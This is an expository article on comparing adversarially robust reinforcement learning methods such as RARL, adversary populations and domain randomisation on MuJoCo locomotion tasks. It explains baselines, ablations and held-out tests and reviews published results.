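# Comparing adversarially robust reinforcement learning methods: baselines, attacks and test environments

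## Robust reinforcement learning and what a comparison has to show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Agents usually learn in a simulator, which never exactly matches the setting where they later work. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, a sensor may drift, or somebody may interfere on purpose. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of training methods that keep an agent's performance up under such disturbances. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 of these methods in one software library. A paper that introduces a new method normally reports that it outperforms an older one, but how informative that result is depends on what the researchers compared the method with and which tests they ran.

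### A simulated walking robot

Walker2d is a flat, two-legged figure in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics simulator for robotics research. The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page, in the manual for the Gymnasium library of test tasks, gives its specification. Six hinges connect the figure's torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet. Every 0.008 seconds the agent receives 17 numbers (the torso's height, the torso and joint angles, and the matching speeds) and responds with six torques, each between −1 and 1. At each step it earns one point for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. The episode ends when the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2.0 metres or tilts by more than one radian, or after 1,000 steps.

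The mathematical name for this arrangement is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state; in practice it is a neural network. The return is the total reward over an episode:

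$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, $T$ is the length of the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, a Walker2d robot that stands still for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points, and one that walks at three metres per second earns about 4,000. If the walking robot falls after 100 steps, it earns about 400. On this task, a disturbance can reduce the total reward most by making the robot fall.

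Three other MuJoCo tasks recur in the robustness literature. In Hopper, a one-legged figure with three hinges must hop forward, according to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional running figure, and Ant is a four-legged robot that runs in three dimensions.

Most robust methods modify a base algorithm, usually one of three. TRPO, from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), improves the policy in steps and limits how much each step can change the action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policy. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), is a simpler successor. It replaces TRPO's hard limit with a clipped objective, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set amount, such as 20 per cent, in one update. SAC, from *Soft Actor-Critic*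 (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), reuses stored experience and maximises reward together with the randomness of the agent's actions.

### Three objectives

Let $\delta$ stand for a disturbance, which could be a changed friction value or a rule for pushing the robot, and let $J(\pi, \delta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ while $\delta$ is in force. Ordinary reinforcement learning ignores disturbances altogether and maximises the nominal return:

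$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi, 0)$$

A designer who knows roughly what may vary can train for the average case. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, write this objective as an expectation over randomised environments:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p} \left[ J(\pi, \delta) \right]$$

The symbol $p$ is the probability distribution from which the simulator draws its friction, mass and so on, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. The worst-case objective drops the probabilities and keeps only a set $\Delta$ of permitted disturbances:

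$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; J(\pi, \delta)$$

The inner minimum finds the most harmful disturbance in $\Delta$ for each policy, and the outer maximum finds the policy with the best worst-case result.

The policy with the higher average return can have the lower worst-case return. Suppose policy A earns 5,000 on a normal floor and 1,000 on a slippery one, while policy B earns 2,800 on both. If the two floors are equally likely, A has the higher average (3,000 against 2,800), but B has the higher worst case (2,800 against 1,000). The average also depends on the chosen probabilities. If the floor is slippery 60 per cent of the time, A's average falls to 2,600, below B's. Some researchers compromise between the two objectives by using CVaR, the average over only the worst fraction of cases.

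Worst-case training also involves an arbitrary choice, the size of $\Delta$. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, point out that an extremely large set forces the policy to do equally well in every conceivable environment, and that it ends up picking all actions with equal probability. Such a policy is robust but useless, so calling an agent robust means little without stating what disturbances it is robust to and how strong they are.

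Another difficulty is that nobody can search all of $\Delta$ for the minimum on a realistic task, so researchers train an attacker and report the agent's return under attack. The true minimum can be lower than this return but not higher, so the reported return is an optimistic estimate of the worst case. A weaker attacker makes the estimate more optimistic.

### Where disturbances enter

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) identifies where things can go wrong in a single step of the interaction between agent and environment. The simulator produces a state and a reward, and an error may alter either one before it reaches the agent. The action the agent picks may change on its way to the motors, and the environment that executes it may differ from the one in training.

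On Walker2d, an observation disturbance could be a wrong reading of the torso's angle. The wrong reading doesn't move the robot's body, so, as Schott and colleagues point out, it matters only if it changes the policy's action at that step. An action disturbance could be a knee motor that delivers less torque than the agent commanded. A physics disturbance could be a heavier torso, a slippery floor or a gust of wind. It acts directly on the robot's next state, so even a single gust affects everything that follows.

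Gu and colleagues include rewards among the signals that can go wrong, whereas Schott and colleagues leave them out of robustness after deployment, because the agent needs the reward function only during training. Both positions make sense, because a corrupted reward can spoil training but can't affect a trained Walker2d policy, which takes 17 measurements as input and no reward.

A threat model states which of these places an adversary may attack, how strongly, and what the adversary knows. The strength is usually a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) considers observation attacks in which the adversary may shift each number in the observation by at most $\epsilon$ at every step. Two papers that both report "return under attack" may have used different budgets or attacked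 different things, in which case their numbers aren't comparable.

### Training regimes

The simplest training regime is undisturbed training, which runs the base algorithm in the default simulator. The next simplest is training with random noise, in which the simulator adds small random errors to the observations or actions at every step. Schott and colleagues judge this general kind of noise suitable for mild uncertainty, but usually unsuitable for preparing agents for targeted attacks or abrupt changes in physics.

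Domain randomisation draws physical parameters from set ranges, typically once per episode, so a Walker2d agent might train with a heavy torso in one episode and on a slick floor in the next. It aims at the average-case objective and depends heavily on the choice of which parameters to vary and how widely.

Adversarial training aims to improve worst-case performance. In its basic form, a second policy, the adversary, learns alongside the agent and receives the negative of the agent's reward. RARL, published in 2017, is the best-known early example. The adversary approximates the minimum in the formula, but imperfectly, because it may settle on one style of attack that the agent learns to counter while other attacks remain effective. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train several adversaries at once and draw one at random for each episode.

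The remaining regime adds a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that the learning algorithm minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the base algorithm's own loss. In one common version, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}$ measures how much the policy's action probabilities could change if the observation moved anywhere within the budget $\epsilon$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily such changes are penalized. An attacker who alters observations has little influence over a policy that barely reacts to small shifts in its input. Andam and colleagues note that this approach needs no extra episodes under attack, so it tends to require less simulation than training against an adversary.

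They also prove that the loss of return under the worst attack is at most

$$\frac{2\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \times \bar{D}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step and $\bar{D}$ is the average distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the attack, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This justifies the penalty as a direction to push in. As a guarantee it is weak. With the common setting $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is $20{,}000\, r_{\max}$, while no two policies can differ in discounted return by more than $200\, r_{\max}$ in the first place, so the bound gives no information unless $\bar{D}$ is below 0.01. Evidence that a penalty works has to come from experiments.

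These regimes also mix. A researcher can train against an adversary and add a penalty, or randomise the physics and add noise as well.

### The grid of regimes and tests

A comparison of robust methods is easiest to judge as a grid. Each row is a training regime, each column is a test condition, and each cell gives the return of agents trained under that regime and tested under that condition. The table below is a small example for Walker2d with invented figures.

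| Training regime (invented returns) | No disturbance | Altered friction and mass | Learned attacker pushes the torso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 5,000 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Domain randomisation | 4,700 | 3,900 | 2,600 |
| One adversary (the new method) | 4,400 | 2,300 | 2,900 |

Leaving out domain randomisation can hide a better alternative to the adversarial method. Suppose a paper proposes the adversarial method and reports only the undisturbed and adversarial rows. The new method scores 600 points lower without disturbance, but 500 higher under altered physics and 2,000 higher under attack. Domain randomisation, which the paper omits, has a higher average over the three tests than the adversarial method (3,733 against 3,200) and a higher worst score (2,600 against 2,300).

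Reading a single column misleads just as easily. The adversarial method ranks first in the attack column, while undisturbed training ranks first in the no-disturbance column, even though its agent loses more than four fifths of its return once the attacker starts pushing. A user who expects only pushes should still choose the adversarial method, but a paper should state that intended use before choosing a column, rather than report only the column where its method leads.

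Each column in a results table must also use the same test for every agent. Scores are not comparable if each agent faces the adversary from its own training, because, as Vinitsky and colleagues warn, a high return may only mean that the adversary was weak. A fair test with learned attackers trains a new attacker against each agent, using the same procedure, budget and effort. Tasks with the same name can also differ between versions. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9; version 5 gives both feet 1.9. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* overview warns that training results from versions 4 and 5 differ, so a score copied from an older paper may belong in a different column.

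Some columns should be held-out tests, with conditions that the researchers used neither for training nor for choosing settings. An agent trained with domain randomisation over friction should do well when the test varies friction within the same range. Success under a change its designers did not prepare it for is more informative. A gap of 300 points, like the one in the attack column, may come from luck in training, so each cell needs several training seeds and a summary such as the interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the results).

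### Three claims that papers merge

"Our method improves robustness" can mean that the method beats training without disturbances. To support this, a paper's results table needs a row for an agent trained without disturbances, using the same base algorithm and the same amount of training, and at least one column for tests with a disturbance. This claim is modest and the easiest to establish. In the invented grid, the claim holds for both robust methods.

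The sentence can also mean that the method beats other robust methods. Supporting that claim requires results for those methods too, with settings chosen as carefully as the new method's, and test conditions that nobody designed around the new method. Gu and colleagues complain that evaluations often use one-off environments that may be narrow or over-fitted to the algorithm under study. Readers also can't infer missing results from a method's stated purpose. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a PPO-based method built to resist observation attacks also came first under action disturbances, while domain randomisation on top of SAC came first under altered physics. Those two agents differ in both base algorithm and training regime, so their ranking alone can't show which regime is better.

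The most ambitious reading of a comparison is that the method's new component causes the gain. But a new method often includes other changes, such as a larger network or better settings, and any of these could be responsible. An ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves everything else unchanged, can test this.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from extra changes in its code rather than from the clipped objective, which researchers had widely credited. They identified nine such changes in the standard PPO code, among them rescaled rewards, a different initialisation of the network and a learning rate that shrinks during training. They first switched four of these on and off in all 16 combinations, on Walker2d and on a humanoid robot, and found that three of the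 four had a significant effect on reward. They then ran PPO and TRPO each with and without such extras, training at least 80 agents for every estimate. The extras changed the return more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did. Comparing standard PPO with standard TRPO could not have shown this, because the two differ in both the algorithm and the extras.

The same mistake is easy to make with robust methods. ATLA-SA, one of the methods in the library of Chen and colleagues, combines a learned adversary with a memory of past observations and a penalty of the kind described above. If it beats plain PPO, the improvement may come from the adversary, the memory or the penalty. Fully separating their effects takes eight rows, one for each combination of the three.

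## One adversary and one baseline: the 2017 RARL experiments

RARL is a simpler case than ATLA-SA because it adds only a learned adversary to its base algorithm. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) compared it with a single baseline, the same algorithm trained without disturbances. Their experiments are good evidence that RARL beats undisturbed training, but much weaker evidence that the adversary is the reason, since other differences between the two training regimes could have produced the same gain.

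### How RARL trains an agent

RARL borrows from robust control engineering the idea of treating errors in a simulator as extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like a force pushing against the motion of the robot's foot. A robot that copes with every push of a certain strength should also cope with an unfamiliar floor. RARL relies on its adversary to find the most harmful pushes.

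At each step the agent and the adversary both observe the state $s_t$. The agent chooses its torques $a_t$, the adversary chooses a force $w_t$, and the simulator computes the next state from both. Because their rewards are exact opposites, this is a zero-sum game. With $\nu$ for the adversary's policy, the worst-case objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t, w_t)\right]$$

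The adversary can push on body parts that the researchers picked in advance, but it can't control the motors. It pushes on both feet of Walker2d, the single foot of Hopper, and the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah. A cap limits the size of the force. With a cap of zero, RARL reduces to ordinary training. Raising the cap makes the agent train on worse episodes, which Pinto and colleagues compare to optimising CVaR for a smaller fraction of cases. If the cap is too high, the adversary always wins and the agent learns nothing useful.

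Training alternates between the two players:

1. Both networks start with random weights.
2. The adversary stays fixed while TRPO updates the agent $N_\mu$ times, on episodes in which the adversary pushes.
3. The agent stays fixed while TRPO updates the adversary $N_\nu$ times.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until training ends.

The alternation matters because an agent that always faced the same frozen adversary could learn to counter that adversary's habits and little else.

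### The five tasks and their results

Pinto and colleagues used Walker2d, Hopper, HalfCheetah and two other MuJoCo tasks: InvertedPendulum, in which a cart balances a pole, and Swimmer, in which a three-link body moves through a viscous fluid. RARL and the TRPO baseline had the same network size and trained for 500 iterations (100 on the easy InvertedPendulum). The researchers trained 50 policies per task from different seeds, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues later used ten.

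The first test had no disturbance. Averaged over the seeds, RARL earned a higher return than TRPO on every task except InvertedPendulum, where the two were about equal. The paper gives exact figures only for the best policy that each method produced:

| Task (return of the best policy) | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
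| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

RARL's best policy is about 7 per cent ahead of the baseline's on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent ahead on Walker2d, but marginally behind on Swimmer and Hopper. RARL's average was still higher on those last two tasks, so its advantage there must come from producing fewer bad policies. The ± figures are standard deviations for one selected policy, so they don't show how much the result varies between seeds. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) also reports that training with adversaries raised the return in tests without disturbance, so the effect isn't limited to one experiment.

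For the second test, the researchers froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's agents did better than the TRPO baseline's. Pinto and colleagues attribute this to RARL's agents having trained against similar adversaries, whereas the TRPO agents had not been pushed during training. The test measures resistance to pushes fairly but is a poor measure of broader robustness. Even resistance to pushes may be narrow, since Vinitsky and colleagues later found that agents trained against one adversary were highly exploitable by new ones.

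The third set of tests varied torso mass (pole mass in InvertedPendulum) on four tasks, friction on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and both together on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The tests left out Swimmer because neither change affects it much. The results appear as curves and heat maps, without a significance test. Neither method had trained with altered physics, but RARL's agents lost less return than the baseline's as friction moved away from its training value, and they scored higher at most combinations of mass and friction.

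### Rival explanations for the gain

These results support the claim that RARL outperforms TRPO trained without disturbances. Pinto and colleagues go further and conclude that the adversary finds the hardest episodes and that practice on those makes the agent robust. Several other explanations fit the same results, and each needs a separate control to rule it out.

| Possible cause of the gain | Control that would isolate it | In the 2017 paper? |
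|---|---|---|
| Any disturbance at all | Random forces of equal size on the same body parts, against undisturbed training | No |
| Disturbances chosen by an adversary | RARL against those same random forces | No |
| Varied physics | Domain randomisation of mass and friction | No |
| Extra training | Continued undisturbed training, for as long as RARL trains | Partly: equal iteration counts |
| Extra tuning | An equal tuning budget for both methods | Not shown |

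An agent trained with random pushes may learn a more cautious gait. If it ends up as robust as RARL's agent, the trained adversary is unnecessary. Pinto and colleagues consider a random adversary but reject it by argument, without testing it.

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" rejects the approach of listing the parameters that might vary, arguing that nobody can list them all. This is a reasonable objection to domain randomisation as a general solution, but a weaker objection to using it as a baseline, because the paper's physics tests vary only mass and friction, which are easy to randomise.

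The experiments don't fully control for the amount of training. Each RARL iteration contains $N_\mu$ updates of the agent, so equal iteration counts mean equal training for the agent only if $N_\mu$ is 1, and the paper doesn't report its value. RARL also uses simulation to update the adversary, and a strict comparison would give the baseline the same amount as extra training. The researchers chose TRPO's settings by grid search, which tries combinations systematically. RARL has additional settings, including the force cap and the points where the force acts, and the paper doesn't report how many values the researchers tried for them.

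### What random forces achieve

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, ran several of these controls on InvertedPendulum and on a harder version with two linked poles. Their base algorithm was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), with 20 seeds per method. They measured cost rather than return, so lower is better. At test time they applied a constant sideways force, or changed the masses, and removed all learned adversaries. On the single pole, the four relevant regimes came out as follows:

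| Training regime (cost, single pole) | No disturbance | Constant force of 6 | Worst mass setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Domain randomisation of mass | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |

RARL performed almost the same as undisturbed training here, and domain randomisation did best in the mass test, which its training ranges had prepared it for. On the double pole, the agent trained with random forces did better than RARL's agent under forces from 0 to 2 and in eight of nine mass settings, but RARL's agent did better under forces of 4 and 6.

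However, Lee and Lee drew the random forces from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, whereas the adversary on the single pole could push with a force of at most 2.5. About 40 per cent of the random pushes were therefore stronger than any the adversary could make, which may explain why random forces did so badly on that task. Lee and Lee also introduce their own method, which rewards the adversary for the ratio of the agent's cost to the squared force. On the double pole, this method beat random forces at every force level. A learned adversary can evidently improve on random pushes, but RARL's adversary didn't do so reliably on these tasks.

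Random forces also did well on a real robot. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) trained policies in simulation and ran them on a Sawyer robot arm without further training. For policies that act on the current observation alone, training with random forces led to 18 successes in 21 attempts at reaching a target, against 13 for domain randomisation and 4 for undisturbed training. At pushing an object to a goal, the figures were 17, 7 and 4. Domain randomisation took days to tune, and random forces took a few hours. The study didn't include RARL, but its results suggest that random forces are more than a token baseline.

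However, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained with random perturbations on a driving task were less robust than agents trained with adversarial ones. The benefit of adversarial over random perturbations seems to depend on the task and on how strong the random ones are, so a paper that attributes robustness to its adversary has to compare the two on its own tasks.

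### A study that included continued training

Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built the missing training control into their design. Their method replaces the learned adversary with a calculation. PPO trains a second network beside the policy, the critic, whose output $V(x)$ estimates the future return from observation $x$. The gradient $\nabla_x V(x)$ gives the direction in which that estimate rises fastest, so the attack moves the opposite way by a distance $\epsilon$:

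$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \frac{\nabla_x V(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x V(x) \rVert}$$

The simulator then changes the environment to match $x'$. In HighwayEnv, a driving simulator, it changes the positions and speeds of nearby cars. In FlappyBird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps, it moves the obstacles up or down.

Every agent started as a copy of the same PPO agent, which had trained for 1 million steps in an easy configuration. The baseline continued there for another 2 million steps without attacks. The agents trained with each gradient attack also got 2 million more steps, so longer training can't explain any advantage they have over the baseline. Another agent, Target, trained directly in the hard configuration used for testing, with twice the traffic density in HighwayEnv and gaps of 100 instead of 150 in FlappyBird. It gives an idea of what an agent could achieve if its designers knew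 the test conditions in advance. The researchers trained each type of agent with five seeds and averaged the results over 200 episodes per seed.

They also varied whether the attack used the gradient of the critic or of the policy network (the actor), and whether it changed the environment or only the agent's observations. In HighwayEnv, the critic-based attack on the environment with $\epsilon = 0.05$ produced agents that matched or exceeded Target. The gain disappeared when the attack used the actor to change the environment or the critic to change the observations. Using the actor to change the observations helped a little. So neither disturbing the environment nor using the critic is enough on its own. Schott and colleagues suggest that the actor-based attack creates situations that are unexpected but not difficult, since the agent may be safe whatever it does next. This result is more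 informative than a win over undisturbed training because it narrows down which part of the method matters.

The authors hypothesize that the attacked agents could exceed Target because the attack makes training harder gradually, while Target faces dense traffic from the start. In FlappyBird, the critic-based method also beat every other agent, including Target, at the smallest gap.

The comparison with earlier adversarial methods is less reliable. The study included RARL and fictitious self-play (FSP), whose adversary mixes its current strategy with an average of its past ones. FSP's agents drove about 1,600 metres in the hard configuration, and about 2,000 when the adversary also earned some reward for keeping its disturbances small. Both distances were shorter than the critic-based method's, and RARL did worse than FSP. But in this version of RARL, the adversary trained for 1 million steps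 and was then frozen while the agent trained against it for 1 million. The agent had half as much training under attack as the critic-based method's agent, and the 2017 paper warns against training with a frozen adversary.

Tuning is also a problem, because the results depended heavily on $\epsilon$ and the paper's scores for different values come from the hard configuration itself. Choosing $\epsilon$ from those scores means the configuration is no longer a held-out test, and the baseline, which has no $\epsilon$, gets only one attempt. The study also reports no results for random changes of the same size to the environment.

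### When the alternating updates become unstable

RARL's extra settings may matter more than their absence from the 2017 results suggests. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the method in linear-quadratic control, a setting simple enough for proofs. In one dimension, the state $x$, the agent's action $u$ and the adversary's disturbance $w$ obey

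$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + C w_t$$

and the agent's cost at each step is $Q x_t^2 + R_u u_t^2 - R_w w_t^2$. The last term charges the adversary for large disturbances. Both policies are simple multiples of the state, $u_t = -K x_t$ and $w_t = -L x_t$, so each step multiplies the state by $A - BK - CL$. If this factor lies between −1 and 1, the state shrinks towards zero. Otherwise the system is unstable.

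Their example has $A = 2.7$, $B = -0.45$ and $C = -0.15$. With $K = -4.6$ and no adversary, the factor is 0.63, which is stable. As the adversary learns, it raises $L$, and the factor reaches 1 at $L \approx 2.47$. The agent's cost grows without limit as the factor approaches 1, so the adversary's updates push the factor past 1. A starting policy that is stable without disturbances can therefore fail as soon as training begins.

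A better starting policy doesn't guarantee stability either. With $K = -6.6$, the adversary converges to $L = -2.56$ and the system stays stable. The agent then trains against this fixed adversary. Because the formula subtracts $R_w w_t^2$ from the agent's cost, the agent can lower its cost by letting the state grow, which makes the adversary's disturbances larger and increases the amount subtracted. If the agent trains for long enough, its own updates destabilise the system.

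Zhang and colleagues prove that a modified procedure avoids both failures and converges to the equilibrium of the game. It must start from a policy that keeps the effect of any disturbance below a set limit, and the agent takes each small step only after the adversary has fully adapted to the agent's current policy. In their simulations, simpler schedules often worked too, provided the starting policy met the condition.

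It is unclear how far this carries over to walking robots. A referee noted in the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2020) that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. A foot striking the floor, for example, is far from linear. The 2017 version of RARL also caps the adversary's force instead of penalizing it, so the examples aren't evidence that its MuJoCo agents were unstable. However, they show that the same algorithm on the same system can succeed or fail depending on the starting policy and on $N_\mu$ and $N_\nu$. Undisturbed TRPO has no equivalent of $N_\mu$ and $N_\nu$, which makes an equal tuning budget harder to define and more important to report.

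## Adversary populations: four training regimes side by side

The 2017 RARL paper didn't include a domain randomisation baseline, so its results can't show whether training against an adversary beats simply varying the physics. Vinitsky and colleagues made that comparison in 2020. They trained agents on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant under four regimes: plain PPO, domain randomisation, one adversary, and a population of three or five adversaries. They ran ten seeds per regime and used the same tests for all the agents. The population did much better than the single adversary on Hopper, somewhat better on HalfCheetah and about the same on Ant. Whether it beat domain randomisation depended on the task, the test and the friction range used for domain randomisation.

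### How one adversary can teach the wrong lesson

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot learning to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It then does well in training but may fall over when the wind stops or turns.

Making the adversary act at random doesn't help much. A continuous-control policy usually draws each action from a normal distribution. If the adversary controls the wind, a small spread leaves the wind predictable, and a large spread produces gusts that cancel out on average. In neither case can the wind blow steadily from the north in one episode and steadily from the south in the next, so the robot never learns to handle both.

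Some invented returns make the difference concrete:

| Robot's gait (invented returns) | Steady north wind | Steady south wind |
|---|---|---|
| Leans north | 100 | 0 |
| Leans south | 0 | 100 |
| Walks carefully | 70 | 70 |

Leaning north is the robot's best choice against a north wind. If the adversary switches to a south wind, the robot learns to lean south, and the two may keep switching in response to each other for the rest of training. Now suppose there are two adversaries, one for each wind direction, and one is picked at random for each episode. Leaning in either direction earns 50 on average and the careful gait earns 70, so the robot learns to walk carefully.

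The worst-case objective favours the careful gait even with a single adversary, since its worst return is 70 and the others' is 0. So the objective is fine, and the trouble is that alternating between the two players may never reach its solution. The same holds for any number of adversaries. With $\nu_i$ for the policy of adversary $i$, the population objective is the agent's average return over $n$ adversaries, each of which minimises its own term:

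$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\nu_1, \dots, \nu_n} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, \nu_i) \;=\; \max_{\pi} \; \min_{\nu} \; J(\pi, \nu)$$

The two sides are equal because every adversary would reach the same value if it could find the true minimum. A population can therefore help only by improving training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, by Juncheng Dong and colleagues at Duke University, proves a similar equality for a related method and draws the same conclusion. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theory of why several adversaries help. They suggest that a population may approximate a random mixture of strategies, or may just raise the chance that at least one adversary is strong.

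### The algorithm

In this study the adversary adds its own torques to the agent's, whereas a RARL adversary pushes on body parts from outside. If the agent commands $a_t$ and adversary $i$ chooses $w_t^i$, the simulator executes $a_t + w_t^i$. It limits the agent's torques to between −1 and 1 and the adversary's to between −0.25 and 0.25. The limits are separate because a limit on the sum would let the agent weaken the attack by keeping its own torques at the maximum.

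Training then runs as follows:

1. The agent and the $n$ adversaries start with random weights.
2. At the start of each episode, the program draws one adversary, with equal probability for each.
3. That adversary disturbs the agent for the whole episode and receives the negative of the agent's reward.
4. After 100,000 simulator steps, PPO updates the agent on all the episodes and each adversary on the episodes in which it took part.
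5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat 700 times.

This procedure does not force the adversaries to differ. The researchers rely on different starting weights and random updates to produce variety. If the agent starts to specialise against one adversary, another can do better by pushing in a way that the agent handles poorly.

All the regimes use the same total number of simulator steps, so the population agents get no extra practice, and each adversary gets less training as the population grows. With three adversaries, each gets about 33,000 of the 100,000 steps between updates, and with eleven, each gets about 9,000. On Hopper the researchers tried populations of up to eleven, where their machines ran out of memory. The average return on the held-out tests rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined. They attribute this to undertrained adversaries, which are easy to exploit and give the agent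 bad habits, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown this.

### Choosing settings when the training return misleads

Researchers normally choose the learning rate and similar settings that give the highest training return. This is unreliable with an adversary, because the return also depends on how strong the adversary is. In the wind example, the robot that leans north earns 100 in training against a north wind, while the careful robot earns 70, so selecting by training return would keep the fragile robot.

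Vinitsky and colleagues instead adapted a routine from supervised learning. They trained the agents under one set of conditions, chose settings by average return on a separate validation set, and reported results on held-out tests.

The validation set varies two multipliers, one for the mass of the torso and one for the friction of every surface. On Hopper, both range from 0.7 to 1.3. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the mass multiplier ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and the friction multiplier from 0.1 to 0.9. In each task's eight held-out tests, some surfaces have the highest friction multiplier in that range and the others have the lowest. In Hopper's test A, for example, the torso and lower leg have a multiplier of 1.3, while the floor, thigh and foot have 0.7.

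The agents trained with domain randomisation had an advantage in these tests because they trained on the same ranges of mass and friction used for validation. The researchers call this regime an oracle and include it as a deliberately strong baseline. The held-out tests differ from its training only in how they distribute friction over the body, whereas agents trained against adversaries never saw friction change.

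The researchers used the same search to choose settings for every regime, a control that the RARL paper doesn't document. On HalfCheetah, for instance, the search covered two learning rates and three values of a parameter that PPO uses to estimate how good an action was. It used only one seed, so luck could have affected which settings were chosen. They then trained ten agents per regime with the chosen settings.

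### Results on the held-out tests

| Mean return, eight held-out tests | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |

The population's gain depends heavily on the baseline:

| Change in mean return | Against plain PPO | Against one adversary | Against domain randomisation |
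|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, three adversaries | +239% | +75% | −2% |
| Hopper, five adversaries | +232% | +71% | −4% |
| HalfCheetah, three adversaries | +8% | +7% | +65% |
| HalfCheetah, five adversaries | +15% | +13% | +75% |
| Ant, three adversaries | +13% | +2% | −9% |
| Ant, five adversaries | +10% | 0% | −11% |

On Hopper, training against the adversary population more than tripled the return of plain PPO, but domain randomisation did slightly better. On HalfCheetah, domain randomisation came last, well behind agents trained without any disturbance. Comparing the population method only with plain PPO on Hopper, or only with domain randomisation on HalfCheetah, would therefore have made it look better than the full comparison does.

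On Ant, the gain over one adversary depends on the size of the population, which should be chosen on the validation set. Validation scores are higher with three adversaries on Hopper (2,039 against 2,021) and with five on HalfCheetah (6,323 against 5,912) and Ant (6,438 against 6,432). But with five adversaries, the held-out return on Ant is three points lower than with one, so the population has its 2 per cent lead there only if the size is chosen from the test results.

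The validation results also show why the held-out tests were useful. On Hopper's validation set, domain randomisation scored 2,662, which was 31 per cent more than training with three adversaries. Its lead shrank to 2 per cent on the held-out tests, which distributed friction differently. Training with a single adversary scored 7 per cent less than plain PPO on the validation set but 93 per cent more on the held-out tests.

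### What the averages conceal

The held-out means have no error bars. In an earlier workshop version of the study, the researchers explain that the tests vary widely in difficulty, so a standard deviation across tests wouldn't mean much. That is true, but they could have averaged the eight tests for each seed and reported how much those ten averages varied. The appendix gives a mean and standard deviation for each test, and the means fall into two distinct groups on both Hopper and Ant. Averaging within the groups gives this table:

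| Mean return | Plain PPO | Domain randomisation | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, tests A, B, D, F, G | 420 | 1,608 | 1,166 | 2,192 | 2,148 |
| Hopper, tests C, E, H | 557 | 1,683 | 497 | 603 | 590 |
| Ant, tests B, D, E, G | 5,255 | 6,140 | 5,555 | 5,770 | 5,683 |
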